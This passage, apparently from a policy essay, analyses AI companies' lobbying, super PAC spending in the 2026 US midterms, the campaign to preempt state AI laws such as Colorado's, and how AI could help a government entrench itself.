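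OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress that they had lobbied on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement. Most of these topics have little to do with the safety of advanced AI. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that six technology companies had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet had 88 and Meta had 86.

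It is harder to tell what the companies gained from their lobbying and election spending. The Brennan Center's *Money in Politics Roundup* (2025) noted that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan echoed the talking points of industry lobbyists. The lobbyists may have persuaded officials, or the officials may already have agreed with them.

The number of bills also doesn't show whether the spending worked. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues on which people lobbied in Washington. The side with more money won only slightly more often, and on most issues policy did not change at all. A company that wants to prevent a new rule therefore starts with an advantage that doesn't depend on its spending.

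### What lobbying reports leave out

A federal lobbying report gives a rounded spending total, the subjects lobbied on, the names of the lobbyists, and the agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. The company doesn't have to name the individual officials or say whether it supported or opposed a bill. A person who spends less than 20% of their time lobbying for a client doesn't have to register, so a chief executive who dines with senators usually doesn't have to. Neither does an adviser who plans a campaign but leaves the meetings to others.

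Companies can also leave out state lobbying, advertising aimed at the public, and grants to think tanks and universities. The policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought agenda-setting was the AI companies' most important channel of influence, and much of that work falls outside the reports, so the $7.5 million is a minimum.

### How super PACs work

US law bars companies from giving money directly to federal candidates, and in 2026 it limited each person to $3,500 per candidate per election. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs grew out of the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC* and a lower-court ruling that followed it. A single donor can spend $25 million on elections through a super PAC, more than 7,000 times the limit on a direct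 gift to a candidate.

A super PAC has to name its donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that does not have to name its own. Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, estimates in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and such nonprofits ahead of the midterms.

Voters can also find it hard to see who receives the money. Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that two AI super PACs had each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported that the companies registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. Campaign Legal Center alleges that this conceals which firms make the advertisements.

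### Two networks and a third camp

Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million. It supports light regulation and one national standard that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million.

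The Leading the Future network copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and the two share a strategist, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from Molly White's tracker of technology money in politics. Fairshake built a very large fund, used it to punish candidates who favoured strict rules, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. Leading the Future likewise has one committee for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission.

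The two committees praise candidates in very different terms. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement that recommended a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Neither phrase is about AI. That suits a network that needs grateful lawmakers more than it needs voters who share its views on AI.

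Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It also has one super PAC for each party. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved, puts Anthropic's gifts to the network's parent nonprofit, Public First Action, at $40 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

Anthropic gave its money on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). This restricts the nonprofit less than it seems to, because it can use Anthropic's money for staff and issue campaigns and other donors' money for elections. Outsiders can't check how the nonprofit divides its funds, because it declines to name its other donors. The nonprofit supplied $15.4 million of the $20.7 million that the network's Democratic committee had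 raised by the end of September, according to *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), a page from Transformer, a publication that tracks AI money in politics.

Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they saw as industry allies. Gage calls the groups populist because they object mainly to who controls AI. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI company employees and teachers' unions, and a former official of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together. Both groups want to make AI money a liability for any candidate who benefits from it, which would use Fairshake's strategy against the industry.

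### The fight over New York's 12th District

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Alex Bores, a state assembly member and former computer engineer, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). An early advertisement claimed that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" (NPR 2026).

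Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future defeated its target without gaining an ally, and Public First spent almost twice as much on a losing candidate. According to Citation Needed's figures, essentially all the money Leading the Future spent on attacking candidates in 2026 went against Bores. Before the general election, Sledge calculated that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on this race.

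### The other races

| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2m for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout won the primary and lost the general election |
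| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $310,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Texas 35th District | Public First: $1.5m for Carlos De La Cruz (Republican) | De La Cruz lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques won the primary and lost the general election |
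| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |

The figures come from White's tracker and Transformer's, except the sum for Flint, which Stan reported. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The populist groups claimed a perfect record because all six of Tomorrow Together's targets and all five of Guardrails Alliance's lost. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so ten people lost in total.

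Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, and many of the candidates it backed won, but mostly in safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes the strategy as backing the winners. A group gives fairly small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which earns their goodwill and improves its own record.

The network had done the same in the primaries. In Texas, where a primary goes to a run-off unless one candidate gets more than half the vote, American Mission spent $1.26 million on two Republicans who won outright. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that these races were therefore never close. A group's win rate is thus almost no evidence of its power.

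Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him the groups had realized how unpopular the industry had become. That month Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Why the totals differ

Gage reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million in total, based on Transformer's tracker as of November 6. Stan reports $79 million across 68 House and Senate races, based on White's tracker. Both trackers rely on federal filings, but they don't always include the same committees or update at the same time. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes its list as "a curated set of PACs", so someone has to decide which groups count as AI groups.

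Late filings also change the totals. Gage reported that Leading the Future spent $3.2 million on Graham in South Carolina, and Citation Needed later reported $5.2 million. Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) lists $2.5 million for her from a third committee in the network. That committee ran its first advertisements in mid-October and probably accounts for much of the difference. The trackers also disagree about how much Public First's Democratic committee spent on Bores. Transformer lists $15 million, while Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $13.2 million.

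The two totals are only 9% apart, but the trackers differ more on how much each side spent. Gage's guide lists $27.9 million for the industry's side and $44.4 million, 1.6 times as much, for the safety and populist groups combined. Citation Needed has since put Leading the Future's network alone at $37.6 million. If that figure is more accurate, the two sides' spending was much closer than Gage's guide suggests.

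Some reports gave far larger numbers because they counted money raised or included other industries. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) found that 17 committees had raised over $237 million by June and spent about $54 million of it. White's $250 million covers cryptocurrency as well as AI, and more than $64 million of it went to the Ohio Senate race.

Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). The AI groups' $79 million was about 2% of that.

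### Did the money lose, or did the Republicans?

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won the Senate, so a group that supported Republicans would look ineffective however good its advertisements were. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) found that nearly all the money from the biggest Democratic groups backed winners, compared with 3–4% of the money from the biggest Republican groups.

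Public First's results help separate the effect of party from the effect of AI money, because the network supported candidates from both parties in pursuit of the same aims. The Democrats it supported won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California, while most of the Republicans lost. Voters are unlikely to have both rewarded and punished the same message, so party better explains the difference.

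A Democratic wave could also explain the other groups' results. Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races it chose, but it backed a Republican in each. Nine of the ten people the populist groups targeted were also Republicans. A Democratic wave can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles, but a local quarrel or a strong opponent could.

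### What research finds about money and votes

Winners usually have more money than losers, partly because donors prefer to give to candidates they expect to win. In PaidForPolitics' data, the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races. Researchers have tried to find out how much of this pattern the money causes.

Steven Levitt (1994) studied House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so their personal appeal stayed about the same while their budgets changed. He estimated that an extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars, or roughly $250,000 today, added no more than about a third of a percentage point to a candidate's vote share. At that rate, the $590,000 for Flint in Montana would have added less than one percentage point to Flint's vote share.

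Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments on campaign persuasion, and their best estimate of the average effect in general elections was zero. But they found effects in primaries, where voters cannot just choose their party's candidate. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) found that television advertising moves votes, especially in contests for lower offices, where voters know less about the candidates.

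AI money went to both primaries and state races, where, on this evidence, it had its best chance of affecting the outcome. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reported that groups on both sides of the regulation debate were trying to influence some state contests. The New York primary would have been a good test if the two networks had not been spending against each other there. Nobody can tell from one election whether Bores would have won without Leading the Future's attacks or finished further behind without Public First's help.

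Studies of how money affects lawmakers are no more conclusive. *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite of the expected effect.

Money does seem to help donors get meetings. In an experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2016), a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom were donors, but told only a randomly chosen subset of the offices that the members had donated. Senior officials in those offices agreed to meet three to four times as often. Leading the Future's safe-seat money could help it get meetings in the same way, although a super PAC's advertisement is not the same as a donation and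 the experiment did not test whether meetings change votes.

### Why companies spend so little

Ansolabehere and his colleagues argued that companies would spend far more on politics if money reliably bought policy. The argument is especially strong for AI. The $79 million equals about a day and a half of Anthropic's spending on research computing in the first half of 2026, and less than 0.003% of the $3 trillion that five large technology companies have committed to spend.

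The companies may have spent so little because they doubt that election spending works, as Altman's remark suggests, or because a small amount is enough when lawmakers mostly leave the industry alone. Because the sums are small, the companies could easily spend ten times as much at the next election if they found a method that worked. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million and says it is already planning for 2028.

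### Money as a threat

A super PAC can influence lawmakers without spending money on their races. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), the economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan model an interest group that threatens to support a politician's opponent unless the politician cooperates. If the threat succeeds, the group never has to spend the money, so its visible spending understates its influence. A network with $10 million for attacks may be able to target only one member of Congress, but fifty might change their behaviour if each thinks they could be the target.

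Bores warned that the campaign against him would discourage other lawmakers from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). The threat of such a campaign probably matters more in state legislatures, where races are much cheaper and a few hundred thousand dollars could dominate one.

The cryptocurrency industry's election spending is the main precedent. In 2024 Fairshake's network spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry who chaired the Senate banking committee, and he lost. The next year Congress passed a law the industry had wanted on stablecoins, a type of digital currency. Eighteen Democratic senators voted for it. Some may have feared that the network would spend against them too, though others had their own reasons to want rules for stablecoins.

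In 2026 the industry spent even more to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage depends on frightened lawmakers, who now have less reason to be afraid. Leading the Future has a further problem that Fairshake did not have in 2024, because legislators can see from the New York race that sponsoring an AI law brought $8 million in attacks but also about $15 million in support.

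Researchers could test for deterrence by comparing how many AI bills lawmakers sponsor before and after a nearby colleague comes under attack. Few such attacks have happened, and lawmakers rarely admit that fear of an attack changed their minds.

### AI money on both sides

In 2026 people with large stakes in AI paid for much of the campaign on both sides, whereas Stigler's theory of regulation describes an organized industry facing a scattered public. This supports the pluralist expectation that rivals will check one another, at least on how strictly to regulate the most powerful models. Lawmakers who wanted stronger safeguards had financial backing, and each side had a reason to expose the other's motives.

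On other subjects the rivals want the same things. OpenAI and Anthropic both lobby on copyright, where authors and publishers have the money to oppose them, and on defence procurement, where they face fewer organized opponents. AI companies are more likely to get favourable terms without a fight on issues like these than on the testing of advanced models, which attracts nearly all the attention.

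Some lawmakers who favour strict AI rules now owe part of their campaign to Public First, a network that relies heavily on money from Anthropic, one of the companies those rules would cover. Citation Needed mentions critics who suspect that Anthropic supports regulation that would help its business. That suspicion will be easier to judge once Congress considers a safety rule that Anthropic opposes, because the candidates Public First backed would then have to choose between the rule and Anthropic's position. The newly elected ones will take office in January 2027.

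By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the companies have clearly tried to influence policy, but nobody has shown that their election spending changed a federal law. The effect of their lobbying is harder to judge. Congress takes no action on most bills even when nobody lobbies against them, so a bill's failure doesn't show that lobbying stopped it. A bill that had enough votes to pass and then lost them after the companies began to lobby would be stronger evidence.

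## Has the campaign to override state AI laws succeeded?

Much of the AI industry wants a single national standard that overrides state AI laws. Leading the Future campaigned for one in the midterms, and President Trump has repeatedly asked Congress for one. States are one of the few checks on developers that can compel them to act, so overriding state laws would support the entrenchment argument. The campaign is a clearer test of the industry's influence than most lobbying, because anyone can see whether a state law is still in force. The result is harder to interpret when a state weakens its own law under pressure, as Colorado did.

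### Why a president cannot cancel a state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid act of Congress overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt state law by explicitly barring states from regulating a subject. Courts can also find that Congress did so by implication, because a company could not obey both laws or because the federal rules leave no room for state ones. A federal agency can preempt state law too, but only if Congress has given it the power to make binding rules on the subject.

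An executive order can tell federal officials whom to sue or how to award grants, but it does not bind state legislatures or state courts. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners, but in 2008 the Supreme Court held that the president could not override Texas law on his own. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made the same objection to each attempt to preempt state AI laws without Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

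### Two defeats in Congress

In spring 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation to Trump's budget bill, without any federal AI rules to replace the state ones. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate. State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). Some opponents feared for particular laws, such as a Tennessee law protecting musicians and other states' laws against child sexual abuse material (The Markup, *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*, 2025).

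On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin makes the opposition look broader than it was, because Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise on a five-year ban collapsed.

In November the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump supported him, warning that China would otherwise catch up in AI. Republican leaders gave up in early December.

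Companies that want to avoid a new rule usually have the advantage of defending existing policy. Here the companies needed Congress to act, so the states had that advantage.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025, days after the second defeat. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), acknowledges that a national standard requires Congress to act. Trump instructed federal officials to put pressure on the states until it does.

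| Instruction | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general: create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | The Justice Department joined a suit against Colorado in April and filed in support of one against Minnesota in August |
| Commerce Department: list "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Still unpublished in late April |
| Commerce Department: deny some broadband money to states on the list | March 11, 2026 | Could not apply to any state without the list |
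| Federal Communications Commission: consider a national disclosure standard that overrides state laws | 90 days after the list | Clock starts only when the list appears |
| Federal Trade Commission: explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Draft statement on July 1 |
| White House advisers: recommend a preemption law to Congress | None | Framework on March 20 |

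The law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) noted that the list was missing and that the Justice Department had not mentioned the task force when it joined the Colorado suit.

The broadband threat was probably smaller than it sounded. The Markup put California's possible loss at $1.8 billion, but the state had already committed much of that to specific projects, and the order covers only money that does not go towards building networks. Another clause could matter more in the long run, because in it Trump told agencies to consider withholding other grants from states unless they promise not to enforce their AI laws while they receive the money. A state that accepted would suspend its law without any court finding it invalid.

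The order suggests two main arguments for challenging state laws in court. One is that they interfere with commerce between states, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states.

The other argument is that a state that makes developers change a model's truthful answers forces them to deceive their customers, which federal law forbids. On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft statement applying this theory to Colorado's AI law, which Colorado had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws. In 2009, the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim by the Food and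 Drug Administration that its labelling rules blocked lawsuits under state law. The FTC's theory also assumes that preventing bias requires lying. A lender that stops using postcodes because they stand in for race may make worse predictions, but it has not deceived its customers.

### Colorado's law and its replacement

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law. It covered "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Governor Jared Polis signed it reluctantly, warning that it would create a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

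Colorado lawmakers abandoned one rewrite of the state's AI Act in 2025. In a special session that August, they failed to agree on another and postponed the law's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *News Colorado AI Act Working Group Revision 2026*, 2026). In October, Governor Polis appointed a working group from industry, civil rights and consumer organizations. On March 17, 2026, he announced that its members had unanimously agreed on a replacement.

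Elon Musk's xAI sued on April 9, claiming that the 2024 law violated its free speech and several other constitutional rights, HR Dive reported. The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the suit on April 24. It argued that Colorado was violating the guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. This was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law under Trump's order, according to the National Law Review.

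Colorado's attorney general joined xAI in asking the court to pause enforcement of the law, and the court agreed on April 27. The pause also covers any replacement passed in the same session, and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. xAI thus got much of what it would have gained by winning that request, without having to persuade a judge that the law should be blocked.

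The Colorado House passed the replacement 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. *xAI v. Weiser* (Gibson, 2026), a case summary dated June 1, listed the suit as ongoing, with no ruling on whether either law was constitutional.

| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them |
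| Checks before and during use | Risk-management programmes and impact assessments | None, but developers must document the tool's limits and proper uses |
| Reports to the attorney general | Required when a company discovers discrimination | Not required |
| After a refusal | Explanation, correction of wrong data, and human review where feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
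| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem (until 2030) |

Someone turned down for a job still has the right to an explanation. But the 2024 law would have required the employer to look for bias across all its applicants, which a single applicant can't do. EPIC said the rewrite removed many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado's other laws against discrimination still apply, so a company can still be liable if its AI illegally rejects people.

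### Was Colorado's rewrite capture or correction?

Colorado's rewrite of its 2024 AI law meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. If the 2024 law represents the public interest, the rewrite clearly moved policy away from that interest, and the industry had worked for the change. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports warnings from many technology companies that the law would drive businesses out of the state. Kiowa County Press' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law* reports that Polis's working group closed some of its meetings to the public and used a format resembling one that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had proposed.

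However, the lawsuits explain little of the new text. The working group finished its plan three weeks before xAI sued, and PYMNTS (2026) quotes the law's main sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, as saying the final bill matched 98% of it. Rodriguez also sponsored the 2024 law, which he described to CBS News as "pretty aggressive". Polis had wanted changes to that law since the day he signed it, nineteen months before Trump's order. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in March 2025, so a sceptical governor could stop such a law without any federal threat.

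The order may still have affected the negotiations. Trump criticized Colorado's law by name while the group was working, and consumer advocates may have settled for less because they feared losing everything in court. The group's unanimous agreement fits that explanation as well as it fits a sincere belief that the 2024 law was unworkable. Drafts from the private meetings could help settle this by showing whether the bias checks disappeared after Trump signed the order on December 11.

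The 2024 law never took effect, so lawmakers lacked the evidence of harm that usually leads legislatures to correct a bad law. Nobody knows how much discrimination it would have prevented or how many companies would have left. Lawmakers had to choose between predictions, and the companies making the gloomiest ones had a stake in the result.

Colorado probably fixed real problems with a complicated law but also gave up protection it could have kept. For example, it could have required bias tests from only the largest employers and lenders. Any capture here was weak by Carpenter and Moss's standard, since the replacement law still gives people useful rights.

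### A bargain takes shape in Congress

In its framework of March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, but this was only a recommendation. The first detailed proposal came on June 4 from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI.

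Unlike the 2025 ban, the draft included federal duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft and respond to serious incidents. Violations would carry liability of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said that the safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national version. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helped found the Public First network, objected that this would limit what states could require instead of setting a minimum they could exceed.

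Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place general laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's requirements vary with the size of the developer.

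Congress moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI, though they would probably not do so quickly.

Senators were meanwhile discussing a tougher federal law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks between Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes and let the government block the release of unsafe ones. Companies could appeal to a federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published a text, so the public could not tell which ones.

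After Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan changed her offer. On November 19 she called for floor preemption, under which Congress sets a minimum that overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force. The federal health privacy law already works this way.

A federal floor could still lead to disputes. If Congress required an independent audit every two years and a state required an annual audit by the company's own staff, a court would have to decide which rule protected people more. States could also keep adding stricter rules, so companies would not get the uniformity they want.

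### Would a single national standard be better?

Supporters of a national standard argue that differing state laws hurt small companies most. Suppose a start-up with $5 million in annual revenue sells hiring software in 20 states, and each state's law costs it $25,000 a year in legal work and paperwork. It would spend $500,000 a year, or 10% of its revenue. A single national law that cost it $100,000 a year would cut that to 2%. Such fixed costs are a tiny share of a large company's revenue, so on this argument a patchwork of state laws helps entrench the leading developers.

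The real burden may be smaller, because state laws overlap and a company that meets the strictest one often meets most of the others. The argument is also much stronger for laws like Colorado's, which affected many small firms, than for laws on the most advanced models. California's law on those models puts most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue, the same threshold as in the June draft, so preempting it would do very little for start-ups.

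Expertise is a better reason for national rules on advanced models. A federal agency can use classified intelligence about biological weapons and hire specialists whom a small state couldn't afford. No state has had the power over model releases that the Senate draft would give the federal government. If Congress replaced state paperwork rules with that power, developers could face stronger checks than they do now. Some state officials want federal rules too. *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that Keith Ellison joined a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general in urging Congress to set comprehensive rules for AI development.

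Critics fear that Congress would accept the preemption of state AI laws and pass only weak rules in their place. Mortgage lending offers a precedent. By the early 2000s several states had passed laws against predatory loans. In 2004, a few years before the mortgage crisis, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency exempted national banks from these laws. The office regulated those banks and was funded by fees from them. Unlike the FTC today, it could cite a federal banking law that gave it broad authority. Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2019) found that national banks in the affected states then made many more loans with penalties for early repayment than national banks elsewhere.

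Having many regulators also makes regulatory capture harder, since a company has to win over state legislatures and attorneys general as well as a federal agency. But it can leave bad state laws in place for longer, and one from a big state can affect the whole country if companies follow it everywhere.

A three-year limit on the ban, as in the June draft, is a reasonable compromise if AI develops slowly, because Congress would have to justify renewing it. In a four-year takeoff, a three-year ban would block state rules for three-quarters of that period. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, the ban could outlast the period in which state rules on development would matter most.

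### What failed and what changed anyway

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals, and no court had struck down a state AI law at the campaign's request. Both judges who ruled on requests for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked a law during the lawsuit, denied them.

In March, xAI failed to block California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, because it had not shown that it was likely to win (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed. In July it sued Minnesota over a ban on tools that use AI to undress people in images, which lawmakers had passed 197 to 1. The Justice Department warned the court that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but took no position on whether to block the law (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*,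 2026). The judge twice refused to block it. He noted that xAI had waited almost three months to sue, which made its claim of urgent harm hard to believe (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

States also kept passing laws. Six months after Trump's order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were regulating AI more and more. This suggests that the order did not deter most legislatures, though nobody can count the bills lawmakers decided not to introduce.

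The new Congress is unlikely to give the campaign a quick victory. A bill that mainly preempts state laws would need Democratic votes, but Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities to pass a strict law over Trump's veto. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that this leaves room for a light national law. If the two sides can't agree on one, the state laws remain.

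The campaign has still shifted the debate, in both directions. In 2025 its supporters wanted a ten-year ban on state AI laws and offered nothing in return. By late 2026 the leading bills offered audits, incident reports or even the power to block a model. But states also have to budget for defending their AI laws against companies that the Justice Department may support. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement of the state's law before a judge had considered the arguments, and his agreement could also delay enforcement of the milder replacement.

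## Could a government entrench itself through AI?

A government can become as hard to remove as a dominant company. It depends on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. As AI does more of their work, the government loses less when they refuse.

### What refusal can stop

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers still got into the building and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law about two and a half hours after the declaration. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it partly credited citizens who had resisted and soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively. Machines that followed the same orders promptly might have cleared the chamber before the vote.

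Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them, and that this applies to the security forces and the law as well as to taxes. A government that relies on human soldiers and police cannot mistreat the population they come from too badly, or the soldiers and police may stand aside while others overthrow it. Laws also pass through human officials and judges, who use discretion, and AI-written law might become too complex for citizens to challenge.

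A government could begin to entrench itself through AI without any ruler having bad intentions. Governments will want to use AI to keep up with foreign rivals and cut costs. AI systems serving as officials would not take bribes or build factions of their own. Citizens might see less crime and better services, and elections would continue, while the government became better at predicting and preventing protest.

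An invented example shows how the power to refuse could fade. Suppose an operation needs a share c of a security force's normal capacity. Machines that always obey supply a share a, and people supply the rest. If a share r of the people refuse, the remaining capacity is 1 − r(1 − a), so refusal stops the operation only if

r > (1 − c) / (1 − a)

If the operation needs 60% of normal capacity, the results are as follows.

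| Share of capacity that machines supply | Share of people who must refuse to stop the operation |
|---|---|
| 0% | More than 40% |
| 25% | More than 53% |
| 50% | More than 80% |
| 60% or more | Even a refusal by everyone would fail |

In this example, people lose the power to stop the operation while they still do 40% of the work. The formula is too pessimistic if the machines need technicians, because the technicians could also refuse. Developers could train military AI to reject illegal orders, which would restore some of the lost limit on the government's power.

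### Oil money and AI money

Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a government that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Such a government depends less on taxpayers' consent, and it can pay the army and the elite to stay loyal. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) call the AI version "the intelligence curse". They argue that if AI produces most of the wealth, powerful institutions will lose their reason to invest in people.

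Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the harm began around the end of the 1970s, after governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies and started keeping most of the money. If they are right, who controls the income matters more than how large it is, and a government that owned the leading AI labs would be more dangerous to democracy than one that taxed them.

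The US government is far from funding itself through AI. Taxes on individual incomes and payrolls supplied about 84% of federal revenue in the 2024 fiscal year. Taking all of Nvidia's profit, at its late 2026 rate of $65.3 billion a quarter, would have raised about 5% of that year's revenue.

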